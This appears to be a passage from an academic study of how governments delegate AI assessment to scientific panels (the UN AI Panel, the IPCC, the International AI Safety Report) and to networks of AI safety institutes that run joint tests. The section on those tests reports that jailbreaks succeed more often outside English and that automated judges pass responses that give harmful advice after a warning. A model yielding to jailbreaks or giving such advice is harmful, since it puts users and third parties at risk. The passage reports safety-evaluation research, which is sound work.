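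A scientific panel is harder to check in these ways. States can compare its short-term forecasts with what happens, but not its warnings about unprecedented disasters. Detailed rules do not help, because states could write them only if they knew what a good answer looks like. States can still use budget cuts and dismissals, but governments that cannot tell a wrong finding from an unwelcome one will probably punish the unwelcome ones. For judgements of this kind, states can only select the members carefully and have a second group of experts examine the same evidence.

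## Are scientific panels agents or trustees?

A scientific panel may not be an agent in the ordinary sense if states can do little to control it beyond choosing its members well and asking other experts to check its work. Some scholars would call it a trustee, an actor chosen for its own authority and judgement and expected to serve a purpose rather than follow instructions. The term comes from the law of trusts. A grandmother who puts money in trust for her grandchildren might hand it to a solicitor, who must follow the terms of the trust and serve the children's interests. If she later demands different investments, the solicitor can usually refuse.

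### The trustee argument and the reply

Giandomenico Majone's 2001 article *Two Logics of Delegation* distinguishes two reasons for delegating. Governments that want to save effort need an agent who shares their preferences. This is the ally principle, and it fails when governments want others to believe a long-term promise, because they then need someone who will keep the promise even after the governments change their minds. Majone argued that in this second case governments must fully transfer the power, as people do with property when they set up a trust.

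Karen Alter applied the idea to international courts in a 2008 article, *Agents or Trustees?*. Her argument, put in terms that also cover a scientific panel, runs as follows:

1. States choose trustees for a reputation that the trustees already have. A distinguished judge or scientist brings authority to the job, and the appointment does not create it.
2. Trustees decide by the standards of their profession, on behalf of a beneficiary who may not be the party that appointed them.
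3. Other people accept a trustee's decisions because they believe the judgement is the trustee's own. If states dictate the decision, it loses the authority that they wanted to borrow.
4. States therefore gain little by threatening a trustee. If they dislike a decision, they do better to persuade the audience that the trustee got it wrong.

The first three premises describe scientists well, but principal-agent theorists object to the fourth. Mark Pollack replied in 2007 that a trustee is just an agent with a great deal of discretion. States still appoint the experts, set the budget and decide whether to renew their terms, and an expert who wants to stay has reason to think about all three.

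The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body is evidence for both sides. Its judges fitted Alter's description of a trustee about as closely as anyone could, and the United States still shut the body down by blocking appointments. But this only stopped the rulings and did not produce ones the United States wanted, which is roughly what Alter would expect from pressure on a trustee.

Political scientists have tested the agent and trustee models with data on the European Court of Justice. In 2008 Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla found that the Court tended to rule in line with the arguments governments had submitted, as if it feared that they would overturn or ignore its decisions. Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell reanalysed the same data in 2012 and concluded that the threat to overturn rulings was not credible. The Court could rule in line with governments' arguments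 because it fears them or because it finds the arguments legally sound, so the pattern alone does not show which model is right.

Every panel that states create and can close is an agent if delegation is defined as a grant that states can take back. It is more useful to ask whether the agent or the trustee model better predicts what a panel writes. A panel's findings should shift with the wishes of the states that control its future if it is mainly an agent, but only with the evidence if it is mainly a trustee.

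### How governments approve climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is, formally, a panel of about 195 governments. The scientists who write its reports are not its members, and governments have a part at almost every stage:

- **Scoping.** Experts draft an outline of each report, and governments approve it in a plenary meeting.
- **Choosing authors.** Governments and observer organisations nominate people, and a bureau that governments have elected chooses among them.
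- **Writing.** The authors write the chapters and revise them after comments from other experts and from governments.
- **Approval.** Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without debating the wording. They go through the short summary for policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus, with authors in the room to check that each change is consistent with the chapters.

Governments have more control over the stages before approval than the understated descriptions of those stages suggest. In early 2025 they agreed on the outlines of the next three main reports but not on when the reports should appear. Oweke says that a full cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

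Studies of line-by-line approval disagree about how much harm it does. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive versions of several summaries in 2016 and found that governments' review and approval mostly made them longer. That seems more like clarification than censorship, although added words can also weaken a statement. Mach and a co-author, Christopher Field, had helped run an IPCC working group, so they knew the process well but were not outsiders to it.

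The best-known case on the other side is the April 2014 session in Berlin where governments approved a summary on how to reduce emissions. They removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some governments feared would affect the coming negotiations over who should cut emissions. David Victor, one of the report's authors, and two colleagues described the deletions in *Science*. Robert Stavins, who had led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote that governments would approve that part of the summary only if almost 75% of it was deleted. The figures and the chapter stayed in the full report, where far fewer people would read them.

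So governments could veto statements, but they could not make the authors add a claim that the chapters did not support. Dessein's result on vetoes also suggests that authors who have sat through one such session may leave out of the next draft any sentences they know will draw objections. These studies would miss that effect, because a comparison of drafts would show no deletion.

The IPCC is also a problem for the third premise of the trustee argument, because governments' control over the summary is supposed to make it more valuable. A government that has approved every line should find it hard to dispute the science later. In practice, approval constrains governments only partly. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate conference "welcome" the report.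 These four had not shown that any sentence in the report was wrong, however, and other governments could point out that they had approved its summary.

Chapter authors are close to being trustees. The summary is a joint product, and in writing it they are more like agents whose principals must approve their work.

### The UN Panel's contract

The resolution that created the UN Panel gives governments no chance to approve what the Panel writes. The table sets out the terms that the UN General Assembly adopted in August 2025.

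| Subject | What states decided | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 people serving in a personal capacity for three years, with at most two of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees | Whether anyone may serve a second term, and how to remove a member |
| Selection | The Secretary-General recommends 40 names after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them | How much weight nominations from governments carry |
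| Topic | Non-military AI only | Which opportunities, risks and impacts to cover |
| Reports | One summary report a year on existing research, relevant to policy but not prescriptive | The number and subjects of thematic briefs |
| Organisation | One co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country | Working groups, outside experts and rules of procedure |
| Contact with states | Updates to the Assembly up to twice a year, "to hear views" | What the Panel does with those views |
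| Interests | Full disclosure by candidates and, once appointed, by members | Who acts on a conflict, and how |
| Money | Existing UN resources, plus voluntary contributions that donors make public | The size of the budget |
| Future | The Assembly may decide on continuation in the session that begins in September 2027 | What happens if it decides nothing |

The Panel's members resemble trustees in many ways. They work toward a purpose in a personal capacity, and nobody may tell them what to conclude. But the Panel describes itself more like an agent on the last page of findings in the United Nations report of July 2026, where it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

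The non-military limit is the clearest restriction on content. The Panel's report leaves out military uses of AI and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. Panel members who worry about AI and war might well have wanted a chapter on it. The omission shows that they follow the mandate, but not whether they are agents or trustees, since trustees must also respect the terms of a trust.

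By setting tight deadlines, governments also limit, in effect, how much checking the scientists can do. The Panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and others, created by the same resolution. The Panel first met in March 2026 and had to deliver its first report by July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the next Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027, so the second report is due only ten months after the first.

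Oweke points out that the resolution omits rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. At the IPCC, a plenary of governments writes these rules. The UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own, because governments could not agree on a fuller text and settled for a vague one. This gives the Panel a lot of discretion that no government exactly chose to grant. It also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the Panel has followed its rules. Tucker and colleagues object that the July report does not explain what counts as consensus or how the Panel treats minority views.

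The strongest control in the contract is that all the members' terms end together. All 40 terms began on 12 February 2026 and end on 11 February 2029, so the Assembly could replace the entire Panel with one vote. If the terms were staggered, with a third of the members leaving each year, a hostile majority would need three years to replace everyone, and newcomers could learn from colleagues. The review comes before the terms end, about nineteen months in. Members who hope for a second term, or who just want the Panel to survive, have a reason to keep most governments content until then.

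A deadlock over appointments would also endanger the Panel. The resolution sets no end date for the Panel, but if the Assembly failed to appoint anyone in 2029, the Panel would have no members. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body stopped working this way after the United States blocked appointments. The UN Panel is safer in one respect, because a single state cannot block an appointment in the Assembly.

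### What the drafts show about the negotiations

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and issued five drafts between March and July 2025 (the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists the dates). The role of governments changed in almost every draft.

| Text | How experts would be chosen | How governments would deal with the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, Assembly elects 40 advisers | Elected advisers contribute to the reports |
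| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 experts | A new Plenary on AI meets twice a year and gives input |
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends a closed list of 40, Assembly appoints | One discussion a year in the Assembly |
| Third revision, 24 June | As before, with at most two of one nationality | Up to two discussions a year |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Nationality limit and mention of state nominations dropped, limit of two per affiliation added | Up to two discussions a year, with the co-chairs |
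| Resolution, 26 August | State nominations and nationality limit restored | As in the fourth revision |

The biggest change came between May and June. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the May text would have created a Plenary on AI under the Assembly to discuss the Panel's work and elect half of the committee that chose the Panel's members. The Secretary-General would have appointed the other half. The June text, less than three weeks later, dropped both the Plenary and the committee.

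This fits Oweke's account. He says the developing countries he represented wanted more say in nominations and a light link through which governments could give guidance on administration and governance. Countries of the global North, he says, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The developing countries wanted an agent they could talk to, while the northern countries wanted something nearer to a trustee. Oweke represented one side in this dispute, but the drafts support his account on the main point.

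The June text only partly favored independence, though. Global Partners Digital (2025), a civil society group, complained that appointments had become more state-centric because the draft had removed the independent committee and left the choice to the Secretary-General and the Assembly. In trustee terms, governments gave up instructing the panel when they lost their standing forum, but they kept control over selection by gaining the formal power to appoint.

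The disclosure rules and the military exclusion both became stricter as the text was revised. The second revision encouraged candidates to declare their interests, and the third required them to do so and made donations public. In June the resolution was to focus on the non-military domain, but by July the text limited the Panel's activities to that domain.

On 17 July the two lead negotiators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, meaning it would go forward unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. Presumably at least one did, because the Assembly adopted a different text five weeks later. The two provisions that returned, on nominations from governments and on nationality, both concern who gets a seat. The nationality limit matters a good deal because so many of the field's leading researchers are American or Chinese.

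The changes to the review clause are harder to interpret. In the early June text, the Panel "shall be reviewed", but from late June its continuation "may be considered and decided". The later wording makes the review optional but explicitly raises the possibility of ending the Panel. The zero draft, as quoted by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), had also made the three-year terms renewable once, but that option was later dropped.

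*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) outlined a compromise that governments did not adopt. A council of 40 states would approve the experts and the annual report. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would require two-thirds of the council, or 27 states.

The proposal differs from the IPCC in how it handles disagreement between governments. Suppose each of 195 governments objects, at random, to one sentence in every 200. Under a consensus rule, only about 38% of the sentences would pass without an objection. Under the proposal, practically all of them would stand, because 27 states would almost never object to the same one. Real objections cluster on sensitive subjects and usually lead to rewording, so the IPCC loses far less than 62% of its text. Still, consensus favors the most reluctant government,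 and the proposal's two-thirds rule for amendments would have protected the authors from it. One weakness of the proposal was that the report as a whole also needed the approval of two-thirds of the council, so 14 states could have blocked it even though they could not amend it.

### The appointment vote and the US objection

The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, and other governments expected to appoint the members in the same way. The United States instead asked for a recorded vote on 12 February 2026. According to the United Nations record, only the United States and Paraguay voted against the list, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Of the UN's 193 member states, 117 (about 61%) voted in favour and 72 did not vote.

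The US representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide strategic competition. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), she also said that the selection lacked transparency and that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

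The charge of overreach is weak if it is about authority, because the Panel can publish but cannot regulate. It makes more sense as a worry about influence, since governments that cannot test AI models themselves may treat a panel's advice as a decision. The complaint about selection has more merit. Three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies) reviewed more than 2,600 applications from an open call. The Secretary-General then put forward 40 names for 40 places. The Assembly could only accept or reject the list as a whole, so most of the selection had happened before the list reached the governments that had insisted on appointing the members.

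The supporters did not all want the same thing either. Britain urged the Panel's members to agree on rules for writing reports, weighing evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less expertise, as a "core issue". Britain treated the Panel as a trustee by asking only for a sound procedure, while China treated it as an agent by asking for particular content. Neither country could instruct the Panel alone, and the Assembly as a whole has given it no instruction since.

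The US objection to the Panel has tested the trustee model less than it might seem to, because the United States was only one member of a collective principal that had outvoted it. The two Americans on the Panel, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, kept their seats.

### The Panel's secretariat

A panel of 40 people with other jobs depends on its staff. The staff have no power over the panel's findings, but they can influence the panel because they arrange the meetings, circulate the papers and turn scattered comments into a draft. A tired member who receives a decent paragraph the night before a deadline will probably accept it.

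Over successive drafts, governments moved away from the secretariat they were first offered. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the zero draft included a request that the Secretary-General draw on the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. By June the text named none of them, which is consistent with Oweke's report that governments did not want the digital technologies office in charge.

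They got much the same arrangement anyway. The head of the office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and the United Nations says all three bodies named in the zero draft take part in it. Those three bodies had also reviewed the applicants.

The July report lists 21 staff by role. Nine come from the digital technologies office and hold every post in coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications, but the report lists none of them under drafting. Three staff of the United Nations University edit and help to draft. The other nine come from elsewhere in the UN, including three from UNESCO and two from the International Telecommunication Union, and serve as rapporteurs.

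The three drafters answer to the Panel on the substance and language of the text and to their university on administrative matters. They must also share their work with the secretariat and keep to its timetable. If a drafter wrote a passage criticising how UN agencies handle AI, an official in the coordinating office could see it before publication but would have no right to change it. If the official asked for it to be "looked at again", the drafter would have to decide whether the request concerned the timetable or the substance.

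Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between the science and the secretariat, because the digital technologies office has its own policy mandate. The reporting line for drafters provides part of that separation, but it does not cover the rapporteurs, whose home agencies compete for work on AI, or the fundraisers, who deal with the donors on whom the Panel relies. No one has shown that staff changed a finding. The risk is agency slack by the secretariat against both the Panel that the staff support and the governments that tried to keep the office out.

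### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is a separate assessment that came out of a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, now also co-chair of the UN Panel, to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026.

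Governments advise on the report through an Expert Advisory Panel. The second edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including China and India but not the United States, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The nominees only comment on drafts. Senior scientists, companies and civil society groups also comment, and the writers use the comments where they think it appropriate. The writing team, under a Chair with ultimate responsibility, had full discretion over the content.

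The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedure for the first report in more detail. The Chair decided the scope, picked the writers and had the final say on wording. If the nominees could not agree, the Chair decided, and those who still disagreed could at most have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. At the IPCC, by contrast, an objection from one government can hold up a sentence.

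The second edition shows how broad this discretion is. After consultation, the team narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN Panel. The UN Panel could not narrow its scope so easily, because its mandate covers opportunities and impacts as well as risks.

Britain granted the Chair's authority. The nominating countries did not grant it and cannot revoke it, so they are not the report's principals. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, and the British Crown owns the report. If Britain stopped supporting the report, no treaty or resolution would oblige anyone to continue it. While writing the report, Bengio is about as close to a trustee as a chair can be, but the British government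 could end the arrangement.

The report could give states the second opinion they need when they cannot judge a panel's work themselves, but it is less independent of the UN Panel than it looks. Bengio leads both, and two other members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 report. The UN Panel also cites that report several times. If both documents give the same warning, a minister should give it somewhat more weight than a warning from one source, but much less than the same warning from two independent sources.

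### Which model fits each panel

| | Climate panel | UN Panel | AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the writers | A bureau that governments elect | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The Chair |
| Who chooses the topics | Governments approve the outline | The Panel, within its mandate | The Chair |
| Who settles the wording | Authors for the chapters, governments and authors for the summary | The Panel | The Chair and writers |
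| Who could end it | Governments together | A majority in the Assembly | Britain |
| Closest model | Trustee for the chapters, supervised agent for the summary | Trustee on a short lease | Trustee of one government |

Principal-agent theory explains the climate panel's summary well but its chapters rather poorly. Governments care most about the few pages that ministers read, so they placed their controls there. They leave the chapters alone because they could not rewrite thousands of pages and the summary would be worth little without credible science behind it.

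The UN Panel has more freedom over its text than the IPCC's authors have over their summary, but its future is less secure than the IPCC's. Alter's argument explains why governments gave up the power to approve the Panel's reports, and Pollack's reply explains why they kept some control through appointments, short terms and an early review. So far the Panel has behaved like a trustee. In September 2026 it published a brief on an incident at an American company, only seven months after the United States had objected to the Panel's existence.

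That brief is weaker evidence than it seems, because criticism of American companies is unlikely to offend most of the 117 governments that voted for the Panel. An agent that wanted their support could have written the same thing. A better test would be a finding that most of these governments would dislike, such as that many governments use AI to watch their own citizens, or that the training programmes developing countries have asked for achieve little. If the evidence supported such a finding, a trustee would include it in the report due in May 2027, while an agent worried about the review four months later would be tempted to hold it back until the following year.

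## Joint testing networks

A scientific panel can only assess tests that others have run. Governments run some of these tests through their own AI institutes, ten of which work together in an international network. The network has no treaty or standing international staff, so when one member runs a test for the others, it is not obvious which is the principal and which is the agent.

### The Network and its members

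The US Departments of Commerce and State launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, according to a fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency. Its members are institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In its mission statement, the Network described its members as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

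In December 2025 the members renamed the Network and narrowed its focus to the science of measuring AI. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes this to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade press noted the removal of "safety" from the name, as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The Network was following two of its most active members, the British and American institutes, which had already dropped the word from their own names.

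Members of the Network delegate small tasks to each other, but the Network itself is not an agent because they have not given it any authority. The British institute became coordinator in December 2025, and the members could presumably reassign the role. In each joint exercise, the leading institutes ran models and some other members worked from the results. The leading institutes act for those members during the exercise, but each remains the agent of its own government, which is the stronger principal because it pays the staff and can close the institute.

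### Three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan for languages, UK for cybersecurity | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, UK for cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Several, not named |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Safeguards across languages, hacking skills | AI agents that use tools |

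The November 2024 exercise showed how far results can diverge when competent testers examine the same model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores of the three AI safety institutes (AISIs) on school maths problems and a reading test:

| Institute | Maths, % correct | Reading, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
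| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The three institutes compared code and logs and found that their maths scores differed because their programs extracted the model's answers differently and let it write different amounts of text. The reading scores differed because the US institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two had used basic instructions. Both approaches are defensible, since the first estimates what a model can do at its best and the second is closer to ordinary use.

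In February 2025 the members agreed on more of the method in advance. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time afterwards. Singapore's institute ran both models in all ten languages on Moonshot, its testing platform, and sent the responses to the other members. Native speakers marked each response as acceptable or not, and another AI model did the same so the institutes could see whether an automated judge could replace people. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. The UK ran the cybersecurity tests, using one public benchmark and one that France had developed.

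*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers accepted 85% of one model's responses on average and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). The automated judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted responses that opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice.

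Canada's reviewers, who worked on Cantonese, found that a shared test had to account for national law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

By July 2025 the institutes were testing agents, which can carry out a fraud as well as describe one. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers passed one model on 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 14% to 35%. These rates reflect both safety and skill, because an agent could fail by helping a fraudster or, in some tasks, by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. Each language had 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

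Automated judges did worse on agents than on conversations. Their disagreement with human reviewers ranged from 15% to 41%, and was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. The agents ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what the agents could do.

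All three exercises were mainly about how to test models, and their results provide little evidence about which models are dangerous. This focus suits institutes that need each other's help, because a government is less likely to object to a finding about token limits than to one about its own country's leading company.

### Who ran the models

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the published reports to work out what each institute did.

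| Institutes | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises led | Exercises in which they ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US, Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea, EU | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada, Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are for each institute. They may miss some work, because the November 2024 report names only the three leaders and may describe their work most fully.

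Kenya's role grew, but it did not gain control of the tests. In February 2025 its staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili responses. In July they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring rules. Canada never ran a model either, so wealth does not fully explain which countries did. The records do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

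Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give an institute authority over it. Kenya relied on Singapore for work that it could not easily check, while Singapore relied on Kenyan reviewers to judge the Kiswahili responses. In principal-agent terms, each institute was the other's agent for part of the work, and each had knowledge that the other lacked.

### Where slack could arise

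The delegation chain behind a joint test can be long. For the July 2025 exercise, the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names five outside organisations whose researchers it used, including a university institute and a unit of the national science agency. The department lists the same five for the February exercise in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). For the fraud tests, the Australian chain looked roughly like this:

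voters → parliament → government → industry department → outside researchers, and Singapore's institute for running the models

An institute could shirk when it marks responses. In July 2025 each language had 156 tasks and two models, or 312 records to read. If a careful reading takes ten minutes per record, the job takes 52 hours. A reviewer who glances at each record and copies the automated judge's verdict might need two minutes per record, or about ten hours in total. Few people at the other institutes could read the language well enough to notice.

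Copying would also distort the main finding by making the automated judge look accurate. In February 2025 the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on no more than 5% of the Kiswahili responses, but in July Kiswahili was among the languages with the most disagreement. Harder tasks and different judges probably explain most of the change. But after feedback from the February exercise, the institutes had also moved the judge's verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet to avoid influencing the reviewers. Nothing suggests that anyone copied verdicts in February. Keeping the verdicts separate is still an easy control, and it does not favor any particular result.

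Free-riding is easier still, because the reports are public and a government that contributes nothing can read the same findings as one that translated a thousand tasks. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise but could still read the published results. Free-riders give up some influence over the design of the exercises, and they learn less than the people who do the work.

A member can also try to make its own method the common standard. Based on the reading scores from November 2024, the same model would pass under the American method and fail under the other two if a law required a score of 80. The institute that writes the standard instructions could therefore affect which models pass without changing the pass mark.

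### The 2026 guidance and American interests

In early 2026 the Network published its first list of agreed practices, which appears in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The practices include setting clear objectives, reporting methods well enough for others to repeat the work, checking the quality of results and considering different languages and cultures. None of the list's eight points covers which models governments should test or what should happen if a model fails. The members left open how much evaluators should share about dangerous capabilities, and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it.

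A fuller guide followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for third-party evaluators, who work outside the companies that build the models. The guide builds most notably on the American document NIST AI 800-2. Singapore, Canada and France published separate papers on some of the open questions. The Canadian paper argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model.

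The US institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it openly pledges to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network as well as for good measurement science. It cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2025 instructions and says that its participation should promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It also notes that the agreed practices reflect much of its own work.

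The US institute's statement is good evidence that the government controls it. The statement may be exaggerated, since an institute with critics at home has reason to sound patriotic whatever it does abroad, but the institute's conduct is consistent with it. The institute was absent from the joint tests published a month after Lutnick's instructions, and then helped shape the shared guidance. Writing a standard takes less work than marking hundreds of responses and may have more influence.

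The US institute's promotion of American methods is not slack, because its principal wants it to promote them. Other members might call it slippage if they thought they had entrusted the Network with a neutral task, but they gave the US institute no such task and accepted the guidance themselves, perhaps because they thought the American draft was good. An act that serves a ministry loyally can still disappoint nine partners, so it matters to identify the principal first.

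### Permission from the companies

The first two exercises avoided the access problem by using models with published weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model without asking its developer. The July 2025 exercise included closed models, which users can reach only through a service the developer controls.

Developers decide who may test a closed model before its release. Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that the American and British institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model in 2024. According to the institutes' account, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, they had access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before its release and shared their findings with Anthropic. Hersey added that Britain appeared to be moving away from forcing developers to submit models for testing.

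A developer can withhold something the institute needs, even though it is not the institute's principal. Suppose an institute finds a serious flaw in a model and knows that the developer may deny it early access to the next one if it publishes a harsh report. The institute might soften the report to protect its future work, even if no one at the company asks it to. The inspectorate that blamed a faulty meter to stay on good terms with its host government had the same motive.

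The kind and timing of access also matter. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that many rigorous audits need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. An institute limited to these may miss behaviour that examining the model's internal activity would reveal. Testers who get access only after release can warn the public but cannot influence the decision to release.

By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that welcomed this and set out conditions. It says evaluators should keep full control of what they publish, have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The signatories also want several organisations to work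 at each company and to disclose where their conclusions differ. These conditions would make it harder for a company to buy a favourable result, but a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also end the arrangement.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is aptly titled, because evaluators inside a company could still learn little if it withheld results, as the developer that shared only 16 of its 20 tests did. Governments can compel access only if they have legal powers over the developer, and the Network has no such powers of its own.

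### Orchestration

Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) argue in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* that principal-agent theory covers only part of how governments work through others. They call another part orchestration. An orchestrator enlists a third party that already shares its goal and supports it with money, guidance or endorsement. The third party joins voluntarily, and the orchestrator can withdraw its support but cannot give orders.

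The two arrangements tend to fail in different ways. A principal can choose the most capable agent and rely on contracts and sanctions to control it, so its main worry is slack. An orchestrator has to choose partners for their goals, so it may end up with partners who are willing but unable to do the job. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors backed multi-ethnic local groups that sincerely wanted reconciliation but had little influence, because people on every side distrusted them for staying neutral.

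Orchestration is more likely when few suitable partners exist, because governors then cannot credibly threaten to replace them. It also appeals to governors who face many vetoes. Some states wanted to keep control of reports about disease outbreaks, but the World Health Organization enlisted new networks to share the information before those states could object. The success of these health networks during the SARS epidemic then led states to approve the arrangement. The Network also avoided vetoes, because states could join it without a treaty, which parliaments would have had to ratify.

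Applied to joint testing, the theory gives different answers for different relationships:

| Relationship | Can one side command the other? | Closest idea |
|---|---|---|
| A government and its own institute | Yes | Delegation |
| The institute leading an exercise and the other members | No | Orchestration, with small delegated tasks |
| The Network and third-party evaluators | No | Orchestration |
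| A developer and the institute testing its model | No, but it can refuse access | Neither |

The July 2026 guide is the clearest case of orchestration. The Network cannot order independent evaluators to follow the guide, but evaluators who want governments to trust their results have a reason to do so. The testing exercises also fit orchestration fairly well. Singapore supplied a platform, instructions and scoring tools, and the other institutes voluntarily contributed languages and staff. Members used persuasion to change what they disliked. Reviewers got the judge's verdicts moved, and the July exercise used two automated judges instead of one. Canada's request for more attention to local context had less effect, since the institutes adapted only some of the July tasks to local cultures.

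Orchestration describes less well who is in charge of the Network. In the theory, an orchestrator steers intermediaries towards its own goal, but the Network's leadership changes with the subject, and Britain coordinates partners that include the US government's institute. Much of the members' joint work is still ordinary cooperation between equals.

### Competence and control

Abbott and colleagues had already noticed that support can backfire. In the 1990s, European governments helped their banks grow into national champions. Once the banks were large and international, they depended less on their home countries, and many later lobbied for European rather than national supervision.

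The same scholars turned this into a general argument in a 2020 book, *The Governor's Dilemma*. A governor needs competent intermediaries, but competence gives them bargaining power because they are hard to replace and others listen to them. Tighter control reduces that power but also makes it harder for them to use their skills. *The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (2024) calls this trade-off inherent in indirect governance and applies it to EU agencies.

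The argument fits relations between the institutes better than relations between institutes and governments. Singapore and Britain have led all three exercises, and their partners would find it hard to do without them. Suppose another institute writes 500 tests for Moonshot, Singapore's platform, and then objects to how Singapore scores the results. It could leave, but it would have to rewrite the tests first. By making Moonshot more useful, Singapore would gain influence over its partners without asking for any authority.

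The US institute is a partial exception. It is clearly competent, since it produced the guidance the Network built on, yet a single minister redirected its work. The minister could still exercise hard control because the institute is part of a government department. The dilemma would predict a loss of competence as a result, such as experts leaving or foreign partners sharing less, but nothing in the published exercises shows this so far.

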